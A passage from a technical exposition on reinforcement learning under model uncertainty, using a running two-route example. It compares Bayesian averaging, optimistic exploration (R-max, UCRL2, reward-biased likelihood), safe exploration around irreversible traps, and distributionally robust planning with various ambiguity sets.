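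Shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, meaning that the true success rates really are random draws from it. Consider every case in which the agent would see a particular record. The true rate of route B in those cases averages exactly its posterior mean, because that is what a posterior mean is. The agent's choice depends only on the record, so the same holds for whichever option c it chooses. If v(c) is the true value and m(c) the posterior mean,

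E[m(c) − v(c)] = 0

This is true for two options or two million. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction of this kind when they named the curse.

Suppose that route A is known to succeed 60% of the time and that route B's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Over four trips on B, each number of successes from zero to four then has probability 1/5. The plug-in planner and the Bayesian planner with a uniform prior both choose B after three or four successes. In those cases, B's true rate and the posterior means both average 0.75, whereas the plug-in estimates average 0.875. The two planners make the same choices here, but the plug-in planner overestimates, on average, how often B will succeed when it chooses B.

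The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular road. If B's true rate is 0.50, the Bayesian planner still chooses B with probability 5/16, and its estimate of B's rate in those cases averages 0.70. The disappointment is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for plug-in planning.

For plans with several steps, the agent has to average the plan's value across the possible models, not average the models and then evaluate the plan. For the plan that earns its reward only if two trips on route B both succeed, squaring B's average success rate under the uniform prior gives 0.444. Squaring each possible rate and then averaging gives the correct value, 0.476, because both trips use the same road and a good first trip makes a good road more likely.

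### Policies that adapt to new evidence

For the same reason, a Bayesian agent can gain by letting later actions depend on earlier results. Suppose there is a third route, C, that nobody has tried. With a uniform prior, its expected success rate is 0.5, so for a single trip the agent should take A, which again succeeds exactly 60% of the time. For ten trips, it can do better by trying C once, then staying on C if that trip succeeds and switching to A if it fails. A success raises the estimate for C to two thirds, and the plan yields 6.2 successes on average instead of 6.0. The agent explores without an added bonus for uncertainty because the average already includes the value of what it may learn.

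The agent treats the true model as a hidden part of the state and looks for the best policy given its whole history. An exact solution is feasible only for small problems.

### Long rollouts without built-in conservatism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in offline learning, where most methods penalize actions that the data don't cover. They begin with a game that has two actions, where the data cover only the first, which gives a reward half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty on uncertainty never tries the second action. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly during a test of 100 steps, losing a little reward if the second action is worse and gaining a lot if it is better.

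Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, approximates the posterior with an ensemble of 100 neural networks. It picks one network for each imagined rollout and uses it throughout, whereas Janner and colleagues pick one at random at every step. Using the same network throughout preserves the dependence between steps that accounts for the difference between 0.476 and 0.444. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt as it gathers evidence about which model matches its environment, both during a rollout and later in the real task.

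The rollouts are usually 64 to 512 steps long, although the usual advice is to keep them short. A value function estimates the return after each rollout ends, and with a fixed dataset, nothing corrects that function when it is too high for unfamiliar actions. After a rollout of h steps, its error is multiplied by γ^h in the estimate. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200, so long rollouts replace most of the value function's error with model error. To keep the model error small, the algorithm normalizes the networks' internal features, which stops predictions from growing explosively, and ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.

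Ni and colleagues tested it on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. Scores are normalized so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant, which shows that built-in conservatism isn't always necessary. But it trailed the strongest conservative method on every benchmark average, so the results don't show that dropping conservatism is generally better. The pattern of its successes fits the argument fairly closely. It ranked among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

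Rollout length mattered most. When the researchers cut rollouts off at successively lower levels of disagreement, the locomotion average on D4RL fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the real ones. A small penalty on uncertainty barely changed that average, while the largest cut it to 57.4. The evidence for adaptation is less clear, because an agent without memory scored lower on D4RL locomotion (75.8) but slightly higher on NeoRL (66.8).

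Two features of the design weaken the case for pure averaging. An agent with a correct posterior would have no reason to stop a rollout where its models disagree, so the cutoff implies that the posterior is unreliable there. The researchers also tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, and the rival methods were tuned this way too, but an agent with only a fixed dataset could not do it. Their theorem constructs a case where the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case one, but it assumes that the true environment has positive probability under the posterior.

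### Dependence on the prior

The two priors in the table lead to different routes, and four trips are too few to show which prior is right. Under the sceptical prior, B would overtake A only after thirteen successes in a row on B. An agent that takes A until then never observes those successes. If B's true success rate is 0.9 and A's is 0.6, the agent averages 0.3 fewer successes per trip than it would on B.

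A Bayesian can reply that data can help us criticize priors. The sceptical prior assigns a probability of only about 0.06% to a success rate above 0.6, yet route A's long record suggests a rate of about 0.6. If the two routes are similar, A's record is a reason to be less sceptical about B. The agent could estimate the prior from the records of hundreds of routes, but with only two it can do little more than notice the mismatch.

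The other methods, limiting the horizon and penalizing uncertainty, also depend to some extent on assumptions about the environment. A prior at least makes its assumptions explicit.

### Posteriors that are too narrow

An agent can compute the posterior exactly when its model is a table of counts, but with a neural network it needs an approximation. If that approximation is too confident, it shrinks estimates too little toward the prior mean. For example, if an agent treated its four trips on route B as forty trips with the same success rate, the posterior mean under the uniform prior would be 0.738 instead of 0.667.

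An ensemble can fail in the same way. Each network in NEUBAY is trained to fit the data as closely as possible, and the best fit to three successes in four trips is 0.75. If a hundred networks all reach that fit, their average is also 0.75. Training each network on a random resample of the trips, as Janner and colleagues do, makes their estimates differ, but the resampled rates still average 0.75. Ensembles are better at representing ignorance about actions with no data. In the two-action game, the networks' estimates differed about ten times as much for the untried action as for the familiar one.

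Using fewer networks lowered NEUBAY's average on D4RL locomotion, to 71.6 with 20 instead of 100 and to 65.9 with 5. Ni and colleagues suggest that the limits of current posterior modelling may explain the weak results on narrow data. On one such dataset, hopper-medium, adding a penalty on uncertainty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, as one would expect if the posterior gave too little weight to models in which the policy fails. However, the penalty didn't fix the problem on every narrow dataset, and it made the results on AntMaze worse.

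### Searching many plans with an approximate posterior

Even small errors in a posterior can matter if the planner searches widely enough. *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that any reasoner with limited computing power is subject to the optimizer's curse, because it makes errors in calculating the value of each option. Among 40 options with independent, normally distributed errors, on average about one will be overvalued by two standard deviations or more. The post therefore recommends subtracting two standard deviations of the calculation error from each option's value before choosing among 40 options, and five before choosing among 200,000. Five is somewhat too many, since the largest of 200,000 such errors averages about 4.5 standard deviations. The post recommends a smaller correction when few options are close to the top or when their errors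 are correlated.

The post calls the uncertainty in a calculated probability "Knightian", a term that more often means uncertainty without any probabilities. It accepts that the distinction makes no difference to someone deciding whether to take a single bet.

An exact Bayesian can compute the posterior mean for route B under the uniform prior as a short sum, without error. If the prior is right, nothing needs to be subtracted from that mean, however many routes the agent compares. The argument in *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* concerns errors in computing the posterior, so it gives no reason to penalize a route for the width of a correct posterior. Subtracting two posterior standard deviations from each route would impose such a penalty, giving 0.50 for A and 0.31 for B and reversing the choice. When the errors are equally large for every option, subtracting the same amount from each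 doesn't change the ranking.

For a planner that uses a neural model, though, the problem is worse than the post suggests. The post argues that the number of independent errors in the reasoner's hypotheses limits how many options effectively compete, but a plan can combine many errors. Suppose the earlier example, with three equally good actions at each step and reward errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, runs for 100 steps without discounting. There are only 300 errors, and the highest of 300 independent draws averages about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. But the planner overestimates the total reward of its chosen plan by about 8.5, and the total error of any one plan has a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting five standard deviations would not be enough.

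A better remedy is to correct the reward estimates before planning. If the true rewards of different actions also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, then on average half of each estimate's distance from the average reward is error, so the agent should halve that distance. Each plan's estimated total is then right on average, even for the plan the planner picks, and the correction doesn't depend on the number of plans. But the agent has to know how large its errors are compared with the real differences between actions, and the disagreement within a neural ensemble is only a rough guide to that.

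## Planning on the most favourable plausible model

A neutral planner that underestimates how good a route is stops taking it, so it never gets the data that would correct the estimate. An optimistic planner avoids this by choosing, from all the models that are plausible given the data, the one in which it could earn the most reward, and following the best plan in that model. If the plan does worse than the model predicted, the agent learns about the part of the model that made the plan attractive. Model exploitation then becomes a way to find errors, as long as the agent can tolerate the consequences of acting on them.

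At 90% confidence, the highest plausible success rate is 0.707 for route A and 1 for route B, so the optimistic agent takes B. A plug-in planner also takes B, but only because B's short record happens to be good. If B had succeeded once in four trips, its estimated rate would be 0.25 and the plug-in planner would take A. B's upper limit would be 0.786, still above A's, so the optimistic agent would try B again.

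Suppose A's true rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Each trip on B then yields 0.3 fewer successes on average than a trip on A. If A's limit and the confidence level are held fixed, B's upper limit is 0.697 after 11 further trips with average results, and the agent switches to A, having lost about 3.3 successes. The Bayesian agent with the sceptical prior stays on A even if B's true rate is 0.9. In that case it loses as much in 11 trips, and it keeps losing 0.3 successes per trip on average because it never switches.

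The switch to A need not be final. A's upper limit falls as the agent takes more trips on it. After 23 of them, with six in ten succeeding, the limit is below B's again, so the agent goes back to B for another check.

### R-max

Optimism was a familiar heuristic before anyone proved much about it, and a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques". In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave a proof for a very simple version.

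The agent labels every action in every state as known or unknown. In its model, an unknown action gives the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where the agent receives that reward forever. The agent computes the best policy for the next T steps and follows it until those steps are over or another action becomes known. An action becomes known in a state after the agent has tried it there a set number of times, and the model then uses the observed frequencies of its outcomes.

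With a threshold of 10 trials, route A is known and has a success rate of 0.60, while B is unknown, so the agent treats it as certain to succeed. The agent takes B six more times before it uses B's record. The proof requires a far higher threshold, at least (4NT/ε)³ for N states, T steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error tolerance of ε. For 10 states, 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 64 trillion trials of each action. The proof shows that learning time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can still be very long.

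The proof's central step is a lemma that Brafman and Tennenholtz call "implicit explore or exploit". Rewards in the fictitious model are never lower than the true ones, so the agent's policy is worth at least as much in that model as the best policy is worth in reality. If known actions are modelled exactly, the model and reality differ only on paths that include an unknown action. The model therefore overestimates the policy's average reward by at most the probability of such a path times the highest reward.

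Suppose the highest reward is 1. If the agent has less than a 5% chance of trying an unknown action in the next T steps, its average reward is within 0.05 of the best. Otherwise, it has at least a 5% chance of learning something new. There are finitely many unknown actions, and each needs a finite number of trials, so the agent cannot keep earning poor rewards indefinitely. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of the small errors that remain in the model of the known actions.

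An R-max agent never has to decide whether to explore. Kearns and Singh's earlier algorithm, E³, makes that decision explicitly, which is difficult in a game where an opponent can influence which states the agent reaches. Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for such games. Their agent is optimistic about actions it doesn't know but assumes the worst about the opponent's choices.

### UCRL2

R-max treats four trials the same as none. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, makes the amount of optimism depend on the number of trials. After n trials of an action in some state, it accepts every next-state distribution whose probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

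√(14 S ln(2At/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step and δ the allowed probability of failure. This total is twice the total variation distance. The observed frequencies are thus the reference distribution of an ambiguity set whose radius shrinks as the agent gathers data. A similar margin applies to rewards.

The radius also grows slowly with t. If B had failed on all four recorded trips, its upper limit at 90% confidence would be 0.536, below A's true rate of 0.6. If the confidence level stayed fixed, an optimistic agent would never try B again. Raising the level over time widens the radius for neglected actions until the agent returns to them.

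The agent finds the best combination of a model and a policy by extended value iteration, in which choosing an action also means choosing a next-state distribution from the set. It can easily compute the best distribution by moving probability from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. If two next states each have an estimated probability of 0.5 and the radius is 0.2, the better state gets 0.6 and the worse one 0.4. The agent follows the resulting policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, and then plans again.

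### Why the losses shrink

Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Jaksch and colleagues bound it for undiscounted long-run average reward. With high probability, the agent's set of plausible models contains the true environment, so the average reward the agent expects is at least the best achievable in that environment, up to a small computational error. The agent's regret is therefore at most the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got.

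That difference comes mainly from steps where the optimistic transition probabilities are wrong, and each such step adds at most about the radius times the environment's diameter. The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. It enters the bound because no state can be worth over D more than any other. From a worse state, the agent could reach the better one in at most D steps on average, missing at most one unit of reward per step.

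The radius after n trials is proportional to 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. Adding up 1/√n gives about 19 over 100 trials and about 198 over 10,000. A hundred times as many trials thus bring only about ten times the total loss, and the average loss per trial falls to about a tenth. Over all states and actions, the regret after T steps is at most

34 D S √(A T ln(T/δ))

with probability at least 1−δ. Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is an environment where the expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT), so growth with the square root of T is unavoidable in the worst case.

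The upper bound is loose. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.1, the bound takes about 520 million steps to fall below one unit of reward per step, the most an agent could lose. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) used tighter margins to replace the factor DS with √(DΓS), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced UCRL3, which bounds each transition probability separately and clearly outperformed earlier variants in standard test environments. Much of UCRL2's optimism was therefore unnecessary, because its margins were wider than the data required.

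### Reward-biased likelihood

An older form of optimism changes how the agent fits its model. In the 1970s, control theorists showed that a plug-in planner's estimates for the actions it neglects can stay wrong forever. In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed giving models with high rewards an advantage. As Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, explain the method, the agent chooses the model p that maximizes

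α(t) J*(p) + (1/t) Σ ln p(observed next state)

Here J*(p) is the value of the best policy in model p, the sum runs over all recorded steps, and α(t) sets the strength of the bias. The agent then follows the best policy in the model it has chosen.

The bias moves an estimate further when the record is short. When the expression is multiplied by t, the value is weighted by tα(t) against the log-likelihood of the whole record. With a weight of 5, the agent could raise B's estimated rate from 0.75 to 0.88, but A's only from 0.60 to 0.61.

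The theory requires α(t) to shrink toward zero while tα(t) grows without limit. The first condition lets the data determine the model in the long run, and the second makes the agent return to actions it has neglected. For example, if B had succeeded once in four trips, the agent would take A at a weight of 5 but B at a weight of 20.

UCRL2 maximises value over models within a fixed distance of the estimate, whereas reward-biased likelihood subtracts a penalty for moving away from the estimate. The penalty is easier to use with a neural network because the agent needs neither a confidence set nor a measure of its uncertainty.

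### Optimistic World Models

Mete and colleagues applied this idea to DreamerV3 and to STORM, another neural world model. During training, the agent imagines trajectories and compares the result of each step with its value function's prediction. An added loss term raises the model's probability of transitions followed by better results than predicted and lowers that of transitions followed by worse ones. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities in the same way. Another term encourages varied predictions, so that the model doesn't collapse onto a single favourable outcome. The ordinary training loss still trains the model to fit the recorded transitions.

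The method was tested on Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows about two hours of play per game. Scores are normalized so that 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. The mean score was 97.45 for DreamerV3 and 152.68 for the optimistic version.

Krull and Up N Down account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. Of the other 24 games, 12 improved, 11 got worse and one stayed the same. In Krull, the mean doubled while the median fell, so a minority of the ten training runs produced the improvement.

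| Game | DreamerV3, mean (median) | Optimistic DreamerV3, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 (8,955) | 16,816 (7,215) |
| Up N Down | 24,954 (14,185) | 91,717 (51,325) |
| Private Eye | 894 (100) | 1,676 (100) |
| Freeway | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The evidence is mixed for games where rewards are rare, such as Private Eye and Freeway, though optimism should help most there. The mean for Private Eye nearly doubled but stayed far below the human score of 69,571, and the median didn't change. In Freeway, the optimistic DreamerV3 never scored. The optimistic STORM averaged 6.38 there, against 0 for the original STORM, but its median was also 0. STORM's mean over all the games rose only from 75.90 to 80.68.

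Simulated control tasks give somewhat better support. On a task where the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum and gets a reward only near the goal, the mean score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 with direct readings of the pendulum's state and from 14.2 to 38.6 with camera images. Scores on most of the other control tasks changed little.

The amount of optimism, α, has to be small. Mete and colleagues set it to 0.0001 and found that 0.1 badly harmed performance on a test task. They kept α constant, although the theory requires it to shrink, and they describe this choice as perhaps too simple. They have not proved that the neural version converges. The estimates for the two routes shift most where data are scarcest, but the network's predictions are not guaranteed to do so.

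### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

The regret argument assumes that the true environment is in the agent's set of plausible models and that the agent keeps updating its model. If the agent has only a fixed record to learn from, no new outcome will correct an overestimate. The argument also assumes that the agent can survive its errors and return to try something else.

Suppose there is another route, over an old bridge that nobody has crossed. If the bridge is sound, every trip succeeds. If it isn't, the first crossing destroys the vehicle, and the agent can never travel again. The data don't rule out a sound bridge, so an optimistic agent crosses it. If the bridge collapses, the agent's set of plausible models shrinks as the proof requires, but the agent can no longer use what it has learned. Compared with taking route A, it loses 0.6 successes per trip from then on, so its regret grows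 in proportion to T instead of √T.

The proof for UCRL2 fails here because no policy leads back from the wreck, which makes the diameter infinite. R-max's guarantee still formally holds, but it is worthless because it compares the agent with what a policy can achieve from the worst starting state, which is the wreck, where every policy earns zero. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this comparison by arguing that a learner without prior knowledge can't tell which action is disastrous before trying it. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments where every state is reachable from every other.

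Refusing to cross doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent that stays on A loses 0.4 successes per trip if the bridge is sound. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) credits Marcus Hutter with the general result that no agent can guarantee bounded regret across many environments with different traps. Optimism also ignores how likely the trap is and how much the agent would lose in it.

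A Bayesian agent takes into account both how likely the bridge is to be sound and how much it would lose from a failed crossing. With γ = 0.99, a sound bridge is worth 100 and route A is worth 60, so the agent crosses only if the probability that the bridge is sound exceeds 0.6. If it would lose only one trip from a failed crossing, a probability of 0.015 would be enough. The optimistic agent crosses in both cases, however unlikely a sound bridge is, as long as its set of plausible models still includes one.

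In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) extend the objection to every agent that explores enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, it ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they regard as a severe loss of capacity. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever.

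This is because an agent with this guarantee can't permanently rule anything out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that it has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent, since it compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position, and an agent in the wreck already meets that standard. The result also covers some Bayesian agents if they add enough exploration, but not an agent that accepts never learning about the bridge.

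Cohen and colleagues propose one remedy, in which the agent explores by handing control to a mentor, who takes the risks instead. The agent does this more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This guarantee is more modest, because if the mentor always avoids the bridge, the agent may never find out whether the bridge is sound.

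An agent can also be restricted to exploring only where it can get back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter that cannot recover from a crash. Its method keeps the optimistic bonus for unfamiliar actions but allows only policies under which the agent, if recalled at any time, could return home with at least a chosen probability. Finding all such policies is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. In experiments, including some on simulated Martian terrain, it explored more successfully than methods without the restriction.

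To explore safely, an agent needs a single return plan that works with high probability across the models it considers plausible. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that is certain it can return from a state, but considers two environments equally likely and would need a different action to return in each. If the wrong action is fatal, entering the state is unsafe. To judge an action before trying it, the agent also has to infer the danger from similar situations, so its model must let evidence about one situation change its beliefs about others.

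## Planning on the worst distribution near the estimate

An agent that cannot afford to find its errors by acting on them can turn the optimist's rule around. It values each plan under the least favourable distribution in the ambiguity set and chooses the plan for which this value is highest. If V(π, P) is the value of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and U is the ambiguity set, this distributionally robust planner solves

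max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ]

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) liken the problem to a zero-sum game, in which the planner chooses the best actions and an adversarial "nature" chooses the worst plausible transition probabilities. Nature is only a device, so the planner doesn't have to believe that its environment is hostile. The worst-case value is useful because the policy's true value cannot be lower if the true transition probabilities are in the plausible set.

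Suppose the ambiguity set for each of the two routes contains every success rate within the one-sided margin at 90% confidence, which is 0.107 for A and 0.536 for B. The worst rates are then 0.493 for A and 0.214 for B, so the robust planner takes A. For the old bridge that nobody has crossed, the set contains every rate from 0 to 1, so the planner values the crossing as if the bridge were certain to collapse and avoids it.

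### The robust Bellman equation

A plan with many steps needs a worst case for the whole plan. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed that value iteration can find it after a single change. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the value of action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the highest Q in state s′ and U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the planner allows for action a in state s. The ordinary equation has the estimated distribution in place of the minimum.

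Value iteration still converges, because changing every state's value by at most e changes the smallest expected value over the set by at most e. Taking the action with the highest Q in each state gives a deterministic policy with the best worst-case value from every starting state.

In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the model omits a 1% risk per step of losing all future reward, so at γ = 0.99 a plan worth about 50 appears to be worth 100. The worst distribution within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the model includes the omitted risk. A robust planner with this radius therefore computes V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V and values the plan at about 50 before it acts.

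### Finding the worst distribution

Each sweep computes one minimum for every state and action. Searching over all distributions on the next states would be slow, but for the usual sets the minimum has a simpler form. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas that require a search over only one number.

With total variation, the planner can find the worst distribution directly. It moves probability equal to the radius from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one, the reverse of what UCRL2 does. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected value is 6.8. At a radius of 0.1, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 5.8. At a radius of 0.6, the best state loses all of its probability and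 the middle one loses 0.1, so the expected value falls to 1.2.

For KL divergence, measured from the alternative distribution to the estimate p̂ and with radius ρ, the minimum equals

max over η ≥ 0 of [ −η ln Σ p̂(s′) e^(−V(s′)/η) − ηρ ]

The worst distribution multiplies each estimated probability by e^(−V(s′)/η) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Every outcome loses or gains according to its value, whereas total variation takes from the top first. Take a radius of ln(10)/n, which is 0.576 for route B. The best η is then 0.442, so the weight on success is e^(−1/0.442), or 0.104, compared with 1 for failure. B's success rate falls from 0.75 to

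(0.75 × 0.104) / (0.75 × 0.104 + 0.25) = 0.238

For route A, the radius is 0.023 and the worst rate is 0.494. The planner takes A again. Both rates are slightly higher than under total variation because, at these radii, the inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL implies that the whole KL set lies inside the total variation set.

Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the least total work, probability times distance, needed to turn one distribution into another. With d(s′, y) for the distance between two states, the minimum is

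max over η ≥ 0 of [ Σ p̂(s′) min over y of (V(y) + η d(s′, y)) − ηρ ]

where η acts as a price per unit of distance. Suppose the model predicts that a vehicle will stay in its lane, 2 metres from a ditch. The lane is worth 1 and the ditch 0. At a radius of 0.1 metres, the expression in brackets is the smaller of 1 and 2η, less 0.1η. It is highest at η = 0.5, where it equals 0.95, because nature can afford to move 5% of the probability by 2 metres. If the ditch is 20 metres away, nature can move only 0.5%, and the worst case is 0.995. A total variation radius of 0.05 gives 0.95 in both cases. When success and failure are the only outcomes and lie one unit apart, the two distances are the same, so a Wasserstein planner would also value the routes at 0.493 and 0.214.

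### When a worst case is a penalty

The worst-case value can often be written as the estimated value minus a penalty that depends on the shape of the set. In this table, V is the value of the next state and ρ is the radius.

| Set | Penalty | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ρ × (highest V − lowest V) | The best next state has an estimated probability of at least ρ |
| Chi-square | √(ρ × variance of V) | The formula leaves every probability at zero or above |
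| KL divergence | about √(2ρ × variance of V) | ρ is small |
| Wasserstein | ρ × slope of V | V falls at a constant rate with distance, over a long enough range |

Chi-square divergence is the average, under the estimate, of the squared relative change in each outcome's probability. Chen and colleagues give the general formula for it, which clips the highest values before applying the penalty. The clipping handles cases where the simple version would produce negative probabilities.

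The range and the variance describe how much the outcomes differ in the estimated model, which is aleatoric uncertainty, so these penalties do not automatically reflect ignorance. The variance is 0.24 for route A and 0.1875 for route B, so with equal chi-square radii the planner would penalize B, which has four recorded trips, less than A, which has a hundred. With a total variation radius of 0.1 for both, the worst cases would be 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B, and the planner would take B, just as the plug-in planner does. Huang and colleagues use one radius throughout and describe it as a parameter of the model, not as a claim that the set covers the true distribution. Such a set can guard against a change in conditions, but its radius does not depend on the number of observations.

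The penalty measures epistemic uncertainty if the radius shrinks as the record grows. With a chi-square radius of 2 ln(10)/n, the penalty is 2.15 times the standard error of the estimated rate, which is 0.105 for A and 0.465 for B.

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.600 | 0.750 | B |
| Total variation, radius √(ln(10)/2n) | 0.493 | 0.214 | A |
| KL, radius ln(10)/n | 0.494 | 0.238 | A |
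| Chi-square, radius 2 ln(10)/n | 0.495 | 0.285 | A |

The last two rows should agree when the radius is small. They do for A, but four trips are too few for the approximation to hold for B.

Planning over a shorter horizon, which helped neutral planners with short records, can also be equivalent to planning on the worst distribution in a set. Suppose the set contains every distribution that follows the estimate with probability 1−ρ and is arbitrary otherwise. If the lowest state value is zero, the worst distribution puts the remaining probability ρ on a state with that value. The robust Bellman equation then becomes the ordinary one with a discount factor of (1−ρ)γ. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

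### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation minimizes separately for each state and action. This is only valid if nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call an uncertainty set with this property "sa-rectangular". It is the Cartesian product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. For the two routes, the set is a rectangle because A's success rate can be anything from 0.493 to 0.707 and B's anything from 0.214 to 1, in every combination.

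Rectangularity makes planning tractable. With 10 states and 2 actions, each sweep solves 20 small problems. If the choices constrained one another, the planner would have to find all 20 distributions together, and a plan's value depends on products of their probabilities. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for general sets it is NP-hard to find the worst case of even one fixed policy, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely to exist. Without rectangularity, the best policy may also have to randomize and to depend on past outcomes, because those outcomes can carry information about the probabilities for other states and actions. Rectangularity is hard to weaken. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents it as a minimal condition both for a Bellman equation and for a single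 stationary policy that is best from every starting state.

The drawback is that the worst case can combine errors that could never occur together. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and another leads there with probability 1−p. Suppose p is completely unknown, as when one of two roads is closed and the agent doesn't know which. A set that treats the actions separately allows p = 0 for the first and p = 1 for the second, so both roads are closed and every policy has a worst-case success rate of zero. But if one road is always open, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets through half the time.

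Wiesemann and colleagues let nature choose the distributions for all the actions in a state together, but independently across states. This weaker condition, s-rectangularity, preserves the Bellman recursion and allows an uncertainty set in which only one road is closed at a time. The robust planner then tosses a coin between the roads, because either could be the closed one, and its worst-case success rate is 0.5. Wiesemann and colleagues also derive the set from the agent's observation history, as a confidence region for the unknown transition probabilities, so the lower bound on a policy's value holds with a stated level of confidence.

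An s-rectangular set still allows the worst errors in different states to occur together. Suppose a trip has ten segments, each a separate state, and the vehicle has got through each segment in 95 of 100 attempts. The estimated chance of completing the trip is 0.95^10, or 0.599. By the usual normal approximation, the lower limit for each segment at 90% confidence is 0.922. A rectangular set allows all ten segments to be at their limits at once, which gives a lower limit of 0.444 for the trip. If the errors are independent, a true value that low is about as improbable as an error of four standard deviations, so the limit provides over 99.99% confidence when the planner asked for only 90%. A set that limits the combined squared error of the ten estimates gives a lower limit of 0.545, which is enough for 90% confidence in this plan.

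The rectangular worst case is more plausible if a common cause, such as ice, can affect every segment on the same day. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) models such causes with uncertainty sets in which a few shared factors determine the transition probabilities in all states. The worst case is then the worst choice of those factors. In a numerical example, this kind of set gave the plug-in policy a less pessimistic worst-case value than an s-rectangular set with the same budget of uncertainty. The robust policies from the two sets performed about equally well under the estimated model, so the more realistic set improved the worst-case estimate more than it improved the policy.

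Grand-Clément's notes also cover the "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how many states can depart from the estimate. With at most two bad segments out of ten, the floor for the trip is 0.564.

### Why the KL worst case can be optimal

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) give the strongest statistical argument for robust planning in *From Data to Decisions*. They asked how an agent should predict each option's value from n independent samples, given that it will then take the option with the highest prediction. This question does not assume that the agent should plan for the worst case.

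Their criterion limits disappointment, which occurs when the true expected value is lower than predicted. For a chosen rate r, the probability of disappointment must fall at least as fast as e^(−rn) as the sample size n grows, whatever the true distribution is. Plug-in predictions fail this test because, when outcomes vary, the estimate for a fixed option is too high about half the time, even in very large samples. Many rules meet the criterion, including extremely cautious ones, so Van Parys and colleagues looked for the one with the highest predictions.

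A single rule wins on every dataset and for every option. It predicts the lowest expected value over all distributions P whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies P̂ satisfies

KL(P̂ ‖ P) ≤ r

Any rule that predicts more than this, even for one option on one possible dataset, breaks the requirement under some true distribution.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is P, the probability of seeing frequencies close to P̂ is roughly e^(−n KL(P̂ ‖ P)). If the divergence is less than r, samples like P̂ are common enough under P that predicting more than the option is worth under P would cause disappointment too often, so the set must include P. If the divergence is greater than r, such samples are rare enough that the set can leave P out.

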